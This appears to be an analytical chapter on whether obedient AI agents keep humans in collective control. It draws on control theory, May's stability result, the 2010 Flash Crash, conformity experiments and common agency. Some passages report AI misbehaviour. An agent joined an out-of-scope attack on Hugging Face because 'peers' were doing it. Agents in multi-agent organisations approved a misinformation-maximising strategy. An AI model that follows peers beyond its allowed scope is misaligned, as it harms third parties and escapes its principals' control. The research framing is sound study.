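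Political harm is harder still to divide among those who cause it. In the model in *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026), firms' separate decisions to automate increase inequality and make a successful workers' revolt more likely. A state that represents the owners does take this risk into account. It can limit automation or share the gains with workers, but it prefers repression unless the threat is quite weak or the country has little capital. Repression then allows firms to automate even more.

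## Tight coupling between AI-assisted actors

Coupling is how strongly and quickly one actor's behaviour depends on another's. When a farmer on the shared aquifer pumps heavily, her neighbours' wells drop over a season, so their AIs have months to respond. A trading firm's actions, by contrast, may affect a rival within a thousandth of a second. Under tight coupling, actors respond to one another so strongly and quickly that disturbances spread before anything can absorb them. The result may then depend on an accident.

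### Two shops that overreact

Suppose two shops sell the same goods, and each has an obedient AI that sets its price. Both owners want steady prices, but neither wants to be far out of line with the other. Let *x* and *y* be how many dollars the two prices are above their usual level. Each AI corrects its own price at a rate of 1 per day and reacts to the other shop's deviation with strength *b*:

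d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *by*

d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + *bx*

Adding and subtracting the equations shows that the sum of the two deviations changes at a rate of −1 + *b* and their difference at a rate of −1 − *b*. The difference always shrinks, so the prices converge, but the sum shrinks only if *b* is below 1. If *b* is above 1, each price pulls the other away from its usual level faster than the AIs bring it back.

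Here is what happens if a glitch sets the first shop's price $1 too high:

| Reaction strength *b* | Shop 1 after four days | Shop 2 after four days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.02 too high | unchanged |
| 0.5 | $0.07 too high | $0.07 too high |
| 1 | $0.50 too high | $0.50 too high |
| 1.5 | $3.69 too high | $3.69 too high |

If the glitch had set the price $1 too low, the signs would all be reversed. At *b* = 1.5, the direction of the glitch therefore determines whether prices soar or collapse, although both owners wanted them to stay the same. Testing either AI alone would reveal no problem, since each corrects its own errors.

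A competent AI would probably notice the runaway and could stop it. If the AIs react with different strengths, *b*₁ and *b*₂, prices settle as long as *b*₁ × *b*₂ is below 1. So if one AI reacts with strength 1.5, the other can steady both shops' prices by reacting with strength 0.5. This differs from the aquifer, which one farmer cannot save by holding back alone. But the steadying AI has to know roughly how strongly the other reacts, and its owner may lose customers if it is slow to match a price cut.

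### May's result for many actors

Ecologists long assumed that more complex systems were more stable. In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, Thorne (2026) writes that Robert MacArthur reinforced this assumption in 1955 by observing that food webs with more alternative pathways for energy are more stable. In 1972, Robert May used the mathematics of random matrices to argue the opposite.

May's model has *n* parts, each of which corrects itself at rate *d*. A fraction *C* of the possible links between parts exist. Their strengths are random, with an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. After a small disturbance, the system typically returns to rest only if

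σ√(*nC*) < *d*

With *d* = 1, the links must be weaker than 1/√(*nC*). If a tenth of the possible links exist, the limit is 0.32 for 100 actors and 0.10 for 1,000. The square root appears because about *nC* others affect each actor, and their effects partly cancel when some are positive and others negative.

The result depends on several assumptions. It covers only small disturbances around a resting point, and *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) states it as a limiting result for very large systems. May offered no proof in 1972, and *Dynamical Behaviour of a Large Complex System* reports that Cohen and Newman later found kinds of random matrix for which the criterion can fail. May assumed that every part responds at the same rate. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) finds that large but finite systems are more likely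 to be stable if the rates differ.

The main objection is that real networks are not random. For example, foxes and rabbits have opposite effects on each other, since more foxes mean fewer rabbits but more rabbits mean more foxes. Similarly, if one of the two shops raised its price when the other's fell, the deviations would die out however strong the reactions were. Thorne describes how Allesina and Tang added pairs with opposite effects to May's model in 2012. They multiplied the left side of the condition by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two directions of a link. At ρ = −0.5, the limit for 100 actors doubles from 0.32 to 0.63.

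May would not necessarily have objected, since according to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), the random network was a null model meant to prompt a search for the "devious strategies of nature" that keep real systems stable. Thorne continues that search with a method that can test any network, random or not.

But structure can also lower the limit. If every actor imitates the others, their pushes all have the same sign and no longer cancel, so the limit falls to roughly 1/(*nC*), which is 0.10 for 100 actors and 0.01 for 1,000. May's formula therefore overestimates the limit for traders who sell because others are selling.

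### Perrow on tight coupling and complex interaction

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished coupling from complexity. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so its steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its operators did not expect and cannot quickly understand. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Problems in one university department rarely cause the others to fail, because universities are loosely coupled, though complex. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are bound to happen occasionally, however careful everyone is.

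He also thought such systems have to be managed in contradictory ways. Tight coupling requires central control and immediate obedience, because there is no time for discussion, but complexity requires people close to the trouble to investigate and improvise. Obedient AIs help with tight coupling because they can carry out orders immediately. They help with complexity only if they, or the people they work for, can work out what is going wrong.

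### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered much of the loss within minutes. The staffs of the two federal market regulators published their findings that September. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the trouble began at 2:32 p.m. in New York, when the market was already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce. A mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its selling program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

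High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then rapidly traded them with one another. This trading counted as volume, so the selling program sped up. In a simplified version of this loop, each contract the program sells leads to *m* trades in the following minute, so each trade causes 0.09*m* further trades. The extra volume dies down if *m* is below about 11 and keeps growing if *m* is above that, just as the shops' prices run away when *b* exceeds 1.

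Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. By then the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise, though the selling program kept selling for several more minutes.

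It sold all its contracts in about 20 minutes. The year before, the same company had needed more than five hours to sell as many using traders and programs that took account of price and time.

The pause did not stabilize the market for individual shares. Many firms' programs had independently stopped trading when prices moved too far, which left few buyers or sellers. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

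The selling program followed its settings exactly, but an obedient AI would have followed the company's intention, and the company presumably did not intend to sell into a collapse. The seller's part in the crash is therefore weak evidence about obedient AI. The high-frequency programs are a closer match to obedient AI, because they were meant to sell quickly to limit their owners' losses. Other accounts put more of the blame on faulty trading systems or deliberate manipulation, but the regulators' account is enough to show how a loop between programs can move a market faster than the programs' owners can discuss what is happening.

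### Agents that follow the majority

Language models can be coupled through their opinions. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo and colleagues gave each of 50 copies of a model one of two opinions. They repeatedly picked a copy at random, showed it what all the others supported, and asked it to choose again. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from gun control to cats and dogs.

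Two numbers describe how the agents chose. Let *m* be the share of agents who support opinion A minus the share who support B. An agent then picks A with probability

½[1 + tanh β(*m* + *h*)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their bias towards A. If agents have no bias, a small lead for either side changes at a rate of −1 + β, which is the shops' formula with β in place of *b*. Above β = 1 the lead grows until most of the group agrees.

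A group of agents biased toward A can still get stuck on B if β is above 1 and the bias *h* is not too strong. At β = 2, this can happen if *h* is below about 0.27. For example, if *h* is 0.2, an agent that sees an even split picks A 69% of the time. But if 95% of the others support B, it picks A only 6% of the time, and the group settles at about 94% for B.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs were in this danger zone for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. On one question about gender, adding 35 stubborn agents to 50 Gemma agents changed the group's position, and the change lasted after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

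These agents had no principals and no task beyond picking a side. An AI whose principal has told it what to support would behave more like a stubborn agent than like one of the 50, so the results are more relevant to decisions that principals leave open. For example, thousands of savers might tell their AIs to invest "somewhere sensible", and the AIs might take other AIs' choices as a guide. Each AI may be obeying its saver, but where the money goes could depend on what most AIs chose in the past. A modest change in what the savers prefer might not change where it goes.

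Models differ widely in how readily they conform. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to their peers ranged from 8% to 90% across four models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) finds that all the frontier models it tested conformed, but hardly at all when their peers' answer was far from their own. Ten peers often had no more influence than five. The paper suggests that a few agents could still move a model far from its original answer through a series of small, plausible steps.

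Conformity can also lead an AI to disobey its principal. Großmann quotes an OpenAI agent that took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but added, "peers doing it. We should continue". Not every AI obeyed its principal in that case, so the attack provides little evidence about what happens when they all do.

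### The order in which agents speak

Even when several agents serve a single principal, how they are coupled can decide the result. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, had four agents assess 5,760 invented loan applications. The agents acted as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each saw the earlier agents' opinions, and the last one decided. The researchers kept the instructions and applications the same and changed only the order of the agents.

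| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 72% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 72% | 93% |

Approval rates tended to be lower when the risk manager spoke early. A bank that had never thought about the speaking order would not really control how many loans it made, even if all four agents followed their instructions. Once it knew about the effect, it could choose the order, much as the chair of the irrigation board could choose the order of votes.

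Bajaj and colleagues argue that larger models make the problem worse. Agents running on the larger models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier mistake. But the gap between the lowest and highest approval rates shrank from 59 percentage points in the small model to about 22 in the large ones. Agreement also doesn't necessarily show deference, because four copies of a model that read the same application may agree without influencing one another. The 22-point gap is better evidence of deference, since only the order had changed. All three models are from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

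The order stopped mattering when the agents assessed each application separately and a fifth agent, the judge, combined their views. But with the small model, the judge approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. With the larger Llama model, it approved 90% of applicants with high scores but only 75% of those with low scores.

### How AI delegation could tighten coupling

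The two shops are more likely to become unstable when AI speeds up their reactions to each other more than their corrections to their own prices. For example, an AI may match a rival's price within seconds, while only the owner, who checks once a day, can decide that prices have gone too far. If reactions and corrections both become ten times faster, *b* and the correction rate grow by the same factor, so the added speed does not by itself make the shops unstable. But every disturbance then plays out in a tenth of the time, which leaves people less chance to step in.

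AI also makes it easy to watch many others at once. Suppose each of 1,000 firms reacts to 10 others. May's limit on the strength of each link is then 0.32, and it falls to 0.06 if AIs let each firm react to 250 others. The system becomes more stable if each firm divides the same total reaction among these 25 times as many rivals, because each link becomes 25 times weaker while the limit falls only fivefold. But this stability depends on the reactions partly cancelling. A firm that follows the average price of 250 rivals can respond just as strongly to a general price rise as one that follows a single rival, and AIs built on the same model may be especially likely to move together.

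When AIs react automatically, they remove unplanned pauses, such as the time a manager takes to read a message or the hours an office is closed overnight. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect agents to deal increasingly with other organisations' agents, and warn of failures that no single organisation's controls can address. How strongly those agents will react to one another depends on what their principals ask for. For example, a household adds little coupling if it asks its AI to switch electricity supplier once a year, but more if it asks for the lowest price every minute.

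### Buffers, pauses and slower reactions

A buffer absorbs small disturbances before anyone reacts to them. If the shops' AIs ignore deviations of less than 50 cents, a 30-cent glitch dies out even at *b* = 2. Similarly, a month's stock in a warehouse absorbs late deliveries. Large disturbances can still get through, and because spare stock costs money, an AI told to cut costs may try to reduce it.

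Slower reactions mainly give the owners more time to notice the instability. At *b* = 2, the shops' common deviation doubles roughly every 17 hours. If each AI instead reacts to a running average of the other's price over about ten days, the deviation doubles only every eight days, so the owners have a week to notice. The deviation still keeps growing, because the AIs eventually react just as strongly. Removing the instability requires at least one AI to react less strongly.

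Making agents less responsive to one another can also make them reject valid corrections. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), each model answered a question and was then told that its peers unanimously disagreed. All six methods of making models resist wrong peers also made them less likely to accept correction from peers who were right. *Physics of Agents* (2026), which covers more than 10,000 simulated groups, finds that interaction can improve factual decisions or amplify political bias. People may also want their AIs to react quickly to a shared decision. Farmers who have just voted for a pumping limit, for example, would want their AIs to respond to the vote at once.

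Pauses can leave agents free to react quickly in normal times. Exchanges still use them, and Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025) describes one that stops a price from moving "too far, too fast". According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a 20% fall in the S&P 500 ends the day's trading in both US shares and US share index futures. Covering both markets matters because trouble in one spread to the other in 2010.

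An exchange can pause trading because every trade passes through its computers, but two shops have no such intermediary. Reid and colleagues describe a similar gap on the open internet, where agents from many organisations meet and no central authority can stop them all.

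## Many controllers, each with only local information

Suppose the ten farmers agree completely about where the water table should be and every AI pursues that aim, so nobody gains by cheating. Control theorists call such a group a team. This is the easiest case for turning individual control into collective control, but a team can still fail if each member sees only part of the system.

In control theory, a controller is anything that observes a system and acts on it, and an information structure specifies which controller observes what, and when. Mahajan, Martins and colleagues, in *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, classify these structures by what later controllers know about earlier ones. Imagine several farms along a canal, whose AIs set their gates one after another, starting upstream:

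- The information structure is classical if each AI knows everything that the AIs before it knew.
- It is partially nested if an AI knows what an earlier AI knew whenever the earlier one can influence it. It need not know anything about a separate canal.
- It is nonclassical in all other cases. For example, a downstream AI may measure a flow without knowing the reservoir reading that led an upstream AI to change it.

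A team with a classical structure is in effect a single controller. Partially nested teams are also manageable in a standard type of problem, where the system is linear, the random errors follow a normal distribution and penalties grow with the square of the deviation. Mahajan and colleagues report that Ho and Chu proved that simple linear rules are the best possible for this problem. Nonclassical structures are harder to manage, and they are easy to create by accident. Even one AI counts as several controllers if it forgets between actions what it knew before.

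### Balancing a broom blindfolded

A blindfolded man balances a broom on his palm while a friend watches in silence. Let *x* be how far the top of the broom leans to the right. Left alone, the lean grows in proportion to itself:

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *u*

Here *a* is the growth rate and *u* is the effect of the man's hand. (A real broom is slightly more complicated.) Only the man can act on the broom, and only his friend can see it. Both want *x* to be zero.

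No pair of rules they could follow changes *a*, because the friend cannot affect the broom and the man has no observation on which to base *u*. The man could move his hand on a fixed schedule, but it would suit only one starting position. If the lean doubles every second, an error of one millimetre grows to about a metre in ten seconds.

One person with both powers can easily balance the broom. If he sets *u* = −*cx*, the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = (*a* − *c*)*x*, and the lean shrinks whenever *c* is larger than *a*. Having the friend call out the lean would also be enough.

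Wang and Davison gave the general theory in 1973. A linear system has modes, which are patterns of movement that each grow or shrink at their own rate. Suppose the system follows d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *B*₁*u*₁ + *B*₂*u*₂, and controller *i* observes *C*ᵢ*x* and responds with *u*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ*C*ᵢ*x*. The rates of the modes are then the eigenvalues of the matrix

*A* + *B*₁*K*₁*C*₁ + *B*₂*K*₂*C*₂

A fixed mode is an eigenvalue that stays the same whatever *K*₁ and *K*₂ are. For the broom, *C*₁ = 0 because the man sees nothing, and *B*₂ = 0 because his friend can do nothing. Both products are therefore zero, so the eigenvalue is *a* for any *K*₁ and *K*₂.

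Wang and Davison showed that local controllers cannot shift a fixed mode even with memory, but can bring every other mode as close as they like to any rate they choose. Alavian and Rotkowitz, in *Stabilizing Decentralized Systems with Arbitrary Information Structure*, supply a difficult step that the original proofs skipped and extend the results to any pattern of who sees what. So local controllers can stabilise a linear system exactly when all its fixed modes are stable, meaning they die down by themselves. The theorem covers linear rules that do not change over time. Other kinds of rule can sometimes do more, but none would help the man with the broom.

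The message need not be in words. Suppose the friend can press on the man's shoulders, and *p* is the pressure on the right one minus the pressure on the left. The friend presses in proportion to the lean, the man moves his hand in proportion to the pressure, and the pressure fades when the pushing stops:

d*x*/d*t* = 0.69*x* − *p*

d*p*/d*t* = *x* − *p*

Without intervention, the broom's lean would still double every second, but its swings now halve about every four and a half seconds. Neither controller both sees and steers the broom, yet together they control it. So a team does not need a central controller, but what one member sees has to reach a member who can act on it.

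The theorem guarantees that suitable local rules exist, but not that the controllers can find them. Alavian and Rotkowitz's method for constructing the rules starts from a model of the whole system, so ten AIs that each knew only their own farm could not use it, even if the rules it produced would need only local readings to run.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Pressing on a shoulder serves only to send a message. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) showed that it can also be useful to send messages through actions that carry a penalty and have a purpose of their own.

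In his problem a quantity starts at *x*₀, and two controllers want it to end at zero. Controller 1 sees *x*₀ exactly and adds *u*₁. Controller 2 then gets a reading *y* that contains a random error *v*, and subtracts *u*₂:

*x*₁ = *x*₀ + *u*₁

*y* = *x*₁ + *v*

*x*₂ = *x*₁ − *u*₂

The two controllers share one cost, the average of

*k*²*u*₁² + *x*₂²

Controller 1 therefore sees *x*₀ exactly but incurs a penalty for acting, while controller 2 sees only a noisy reading, *y*, and can act without penalty. Both *x*₀ and *v* are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations σ and 1, respectively. The information structure is nonclassical because controller 1 affects *y* but controller 2 does not know *x*₀. Researchers usually compare strategies at *k* = 0.2 and σ = 5.

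Some engineers had conjectured that linear rules, which multiply each observation by a constant, are always best in problems of this type. Here the best pair of linear rules has a cost of 0.96, barely below the 0.9615 that results if controller 1 does nothing and controller 2 makes the best use of its blurred reading.

Now suppose that controller 1 moves every positive starting value to 4 and every negative one to −4. Controller 2 knows this rule, so it only has to decide whether *x*₁ is 4 or −4 and subtract that number. It gets this wrong only if the random error exceeds 4 in the wrong direction, which happens about once in 32,000 times. Controller 1's moves cost 0.363 on average and controller 2's mistakes add 0.002, for a total of about 0.365. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) uses this rule in a short proof that the lowest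 possible cost is below 0.3742.

Controller 1's action has become a signal. More levels would mean shorter moves and so a lower control cost, but controller 2 confuses levels more easily when they are closer together. The best known strategies balance these effects with a staircase of levels. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, found one with slightly sloping steps and a total cost of 0.16692. Tseng (2019), in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, reports 0.16690, which is very close to the best known result.

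| Strategy | Cost of controller 1's moves | Remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 does nothing | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Best linear pair | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| Witsenhausen's two levels, 5 and −5 | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Two levels, 4 and −4 | 0.3634 | 0.0020 | 0.3654 |
| Kron and colleagues' staircase | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |
| Controller 2 also knows *x*₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

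The last row shows how much of the cost is due to the information structure. If controller 2 knew *x*₀, controller 1 would not need to act, because controller 2 could cancel *x*₀ exactly.

### Stuck with a shared goal

The best linear pair is also a Nash equilibrium. Witsenhausen proved that if one controller keeps its linear rule, the other cannot do better with any other rule, linear or not. If only controller 1 switches to the levels 4 and −4, the cost rises from 0.96 to about 1.31, because controller 2's linear rule does not decode those levels. If only controller 2 switches, the cost rises to about 9. Two obedient AIs with identical goals, each responding perfectly to the other, could therefore remain at nearly six times the lowest known cost.

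An engineer who designs both controllers can avoid this by giving them the same code in advance. Two AIs built by different companies for different principals would have to agree on a code, which is simple if they can communicate beforehand but difficult if they interact only through their effects on *x*.

Such signals are also hard for people to supervise. When the quantity starts at 1, controller 1 pushes it up to 4, although everybody wants it to be zero. A supervisor who knew only the goal would think controller 1 had malfunctioned, and might make the final result worse by trying to correct it.

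Signalling is not always worth the effort. Lu and Li (2026) proved in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* exactly when linear rules are best. If σ is at most ½, the starting values vary so little that linear rules are best for any *k*. For larger σ, they are best only if acting is penalised heavily enough, with *k* above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, about ten times the usual *k*.

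Below the threshold, no formula built from arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms exactly describes a best rule for controller 1. A simple formula could still come extremely close, and the staircase may be close enough for practical purposes.

Longer chains of controllers bring a further difficulty, even if all the signals are linear. Zhu and Başar study three controllers in a row, where the first sees the starting value and each of the others gets only a blurred reading of what its predecessor left behind. The best division of labour depends on σ², the variance of the starting value:

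- Below about 21.9, the first controller should cancel almost everything.
- Between about 21.9 and 28.2, the first two should share the work.
- Above about 28.2, they should both leave nearly everything to the third.

The best rules change abruptly at each boundary. A team that adjusted its rules in small steps could get stuck with the wrong division of labour, because each of the three plans is better than any slight variation on it.

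### The difficulty of planning for a team

Witsenhausen's problem has only two moves, and its best solution is still unknown. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 how hard longer team problems can be in general. In their model, several agents share one reward, and each chooses its actions based on its own observations so far. They asked whether any set of rules for choosing actions earns at least a given average reward within a fixed number of steps.

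Suppose two agents each have two possible actions and two possible observations after every step. Over three steps, a rule for one agent has to give an action for each of seven situations: one at the start, two after the first observation and four after the second. That gives 2⁷ = 128 possible rules per agent, or 16,384 pairs of rules. Over five steps there are 31 situations, which gives more than two billion rules per agent and about 4.6 billion billion pairs.

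A lone agent has just as many rules to choose from, but it can plan backwards from the last step because it always knows everything anyone has observed. With two agents, the right action for one depends on what the other has seen and will do about it, so their rules have to be planned together.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that the question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. This means it is at least as hard as any other problem in NEXP, which is roughly the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. So no algorithm can answer the question for every team in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, however intelligent the AI that uses it.

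But this result concerns the worst case. It does not imply that typical problems are hard, and real ones often have helpful structure, such as farms that affect only their immediate neighbours. It also concerns the best possible plan, when a good one may be enough. Even good plans can be hard to find in some cases, as *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) points out for a version of Witsenhausen's problem with discrete values. For the original version, however, Lu and Li report that Grover, Park and Sahai got within a constant factor of the lowest cost for all values of *k* and σ.

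Collective control also does not require the best plan. Ten farmers control the water table if it reaches the level they jointly choose, even if their AIs' pumping schedule wastes some electricity.

### Narrow tasks in AI organisations

When a principal gives a large project to a group of AI agents, one agent usually divides the work among the others. This division deliberately gives each agent only local information. Shen and colleagues tested how it affects the results. Their agents with narrow roles ignored fellow agents' ethical concerns.

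The researchers set 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. They worked as managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. Each scenario was based on conduct that a US federal agency had punished. One client, for example, was a regional bank that wanted to grow, a goal that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending.

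The other two tasks were software projects. In one, agents built a system to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, using data in which misinformation tended to be more popular. In the other, they wrote a policy for treating patients who might have sepsis, where treating someone cost eight times as much as discharging them. A manager divided the programming among several agents, who had to approve one another's work.

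Shen and colleagues gave the same tasks to single agents running on the same model. They scored each result from 0 to 1 for business success and for ethics. For the proposals, the ethics score measured how well they followed the principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to respect. For the software, it depended on how much misinformation the system recommended or how many sepsis cases the policy missed. The table shows the organisations' average score minus the single agents':

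| Task | Business, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten consultancy projects | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Some of the gap in the consultancy projects arose because single agents refused the job more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. But excluding all refusals reduced the gap by only about a fifth. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from organisations also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical, scoring them 0.38 compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

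The difference arises partly because each agent in an organisation sees only part of the problem. Single agents, who saw the whole problem, always considered ethics in the consultancy projects. On the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while 37 of the 50 organisations relied on a language model alone. Requirements the manager left out of a sub-task tended to disappear, and the same could happen to something the principal cares about.

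But lack of information was not the only cause. In one run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm itself, so it had the information it needed to object, but it approved the strategy. Shen and colleagues also varied the size, roles and email links of 90 consultancies, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on how the consultancies were organised.

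The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that much of the problem came from the particular model. Organisations of Opus 4.5 agents were almost as ethical as single agents in two of the three settings, though the gap on the news task did not shrink at all. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in an organisation, and GPT-5 mini followed the email format too poorly to work well in an organisation. All of these models date from 2025, so the experiment is stronger evidence that dividing up a task can change the result than that it usually does so with current models.

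### Sharing information and its limits

AI agents seem well placed to overcome the limits of local information. People in a large organisation spend much of their time in meetings and still miss things, whereas one AI can send another its entire record in a second. If sharing is complete and immediate, a nonclassical information structure becomes classical, and the minimum cost in Witsenhausen's problem falls to zero.

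This is a strong reply, and it probably holds for many teams that serve a single principal. The agents often do not need to share everything, since a partially nested structure requires information to flow only where one agent can influence another. Witsenhausen warned in 1968 that links between distant stations involve delay, noise and operating costs. AI and modern networks have made many of these links very cheap.

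However, sharing observations does not determine which agent does what. The nine agents that Ezaki and colleagues tested all saw the same evidence that a server had recovered, and most of them crowded onto it. Agents also need a convention for dividing the work, like the code that Witsenhausen's controllers use. And they have to pay attention to what they receive, which Shen and colleagues' agents often failed to do.

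Secrecy is a harder obstacle to overcome when the AIs have different principals. A farmer may want the same water table as her neighbours but not want them to know that she is short of money or plans to switch crops. A hospital may be unable to release a patient's records. An obedient AI keeps such information private even when sharing it would help everyone. The AIs could perhaps share just what the joint decision requires, such as how much each farm pumps, but somebody has to work out in advance what it requires.

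Rivalry makes things worse because it gives principals a reason to mislead each other. A farmer who cares most about her own harvest gains by having her AI exaggerate how dry her well is if her neighbours' AIs will respond by pumping less. The others will then discount what her AI tells them, even when it is true. This goes beyond the case of a shared goal, but few groups of principals agree on everything. Tamper-proof meters would help on the aquifer, but they would not reveal what a rival company plans to do next month.

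Finally, information that reaches every AI may not reach any person. Suppose each of the ten farmers' AIs sends the other nine a one-page report every hour. Each farmer would receive 216 pages a day, which would take more than seven hours to read at two minutes a page. With 100 farms, each day's reports would take 79 hours to read. Each farmer will therefore rely on her AI for a summary.

A summary is enough for carrying out decisions that the farmers have already made, because the AIs can use the full reports, but it may not be enough for making new ones. If the AIs know that the old marsh is drying out but every summary omits this as irrelevant to the harvest, no farmer will propose raising the water to save the marsh. An obedient AI would mention the problem if it knew that its farmer cared about cranes, but she may never have had a reason to tell it that she does.

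## One AI model serving many principals

The ten farmers each have an AI, but all ten AIs may be copies of one model that a single company trained. The bank that lends to the farmers and the wholesaler that buys their crops may use the same model. The argument that obedient AIs keep humans in control assumes that each AI does what a single principal intends. An AI with several principals who want incompatible things cannot obey them all, so somebody has to decide whose intention counts before we can say whether the AI is obedient.

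Economists call this common agency. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) distinguishes two ways it can arise. Several parties may choose the same agent, as when manufacturers sell through one broker. Or someone may already have the power to make a decision that affects them all, as when a state and a federal government both try to influence the same firm through taxes. Under common agency, the principals compete over what the single agent does, whereas in the delegation games discussed earlier, each principal had her own agent and the agents got in one another's way.

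### What separate principals get from a shared agent

In Bernheim and Whinston's model, each principal offers the agent payments that depend on the result, without consulting the others. The agent then acts, and the principals see the result but not the action. Whatever the agent does, the principals together pay the least that would induce him to do it, because any principal can cancel out the others' offers and replace them with her own. If there were a cheaper way to get the same action, one of them would switch to it and keep the saving.

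But the agent may take the wrong action. Bernheim and Whinston show that, under fairly general conditions, separate principals get the outcome they would have chosen together only if, acting together, they could obtain the first-best action at first-best cost. The first-best action and cost are the action they would choose and the price they would pay if they could watch the agent. They could obtain both if the agent already prefers what they jointly prefer, does not mind which action he takes, or does not mind risk.

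Suppose ten fruit growers share a broker who dislikes risk. (The figures are invented, and amounts of money are in thousands of dollars.) The season has a 75% chance of being good if he works hard and a 25% chance if he coasts. His satisfaction is the square root of his pay, minus 1 if he works hard, and he quits if he expects satisfaction below 2. If the growers could watch him, they could pay him 9 to work hard or 4 to coast. But they see only how the season went, so the cheapest way to get him to work hard is to pay 12.25 after a good season and 2.25 after a bad one, which averages 9.75. Hard work costs them 5.75 more than coasting. Acting together, they would pay for it if a good season was worth at least 11.5 more to them than a bad one.

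Suppose instead that the growers act separately, and each pays a tenth of the bonus scheme. One grower can offer the broker a swap in which she takes whatever the other nine pay him and gives him a flat 4. He accepts and stops working hard. The other nine then pay an average of 4.275, so she makes 0.275 instead of spending 0.975, a gain of 1.25. She bears only a tenth of the loss from having fewer good seasons, so the swap benefits her unless a good season is worth at least 25 more to the group than a bad one. If the difference is between 11.5 and 25, all ten growers would prefer that the broker work hard, but their separate offers cannot get him to do so.

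One remedy is an intermediary who takes the growers' offers and makes a single offer to the broker. Bernheim and Whinston stress that the growers must have no way to deal with the broker directly, or they will undermine the scheme as before.

### Bidding for a decision

*Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies a simpler case in which everyone can see what the agent does and the principals know one another's values. Each principal submits a menu of what she will pay for each option. The agent has no preferences of its own and picks the option with the highest total payment.

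| | Option a | Option b | Option c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to principal 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Value to principal 2 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| **Total value** | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Principal 1's truthful offer | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Principal 2's truthful offer | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| **Total offer** | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A menu is truthful if the differences between its offers match the differences between the principal's values, except that no offer can fall below zero. Here principal 1 offers 3 less than each option is worth to her, and principal 2 offers 2 less. The agent does equally well from all three options, and in equilibrium it chooses b, which has the highest total value. Principal 1 gains 3, principal 2 gains 2 and the agent gets 7. Bernheim and Whinston prove that truthful equilibria always select an option with the highest total value.

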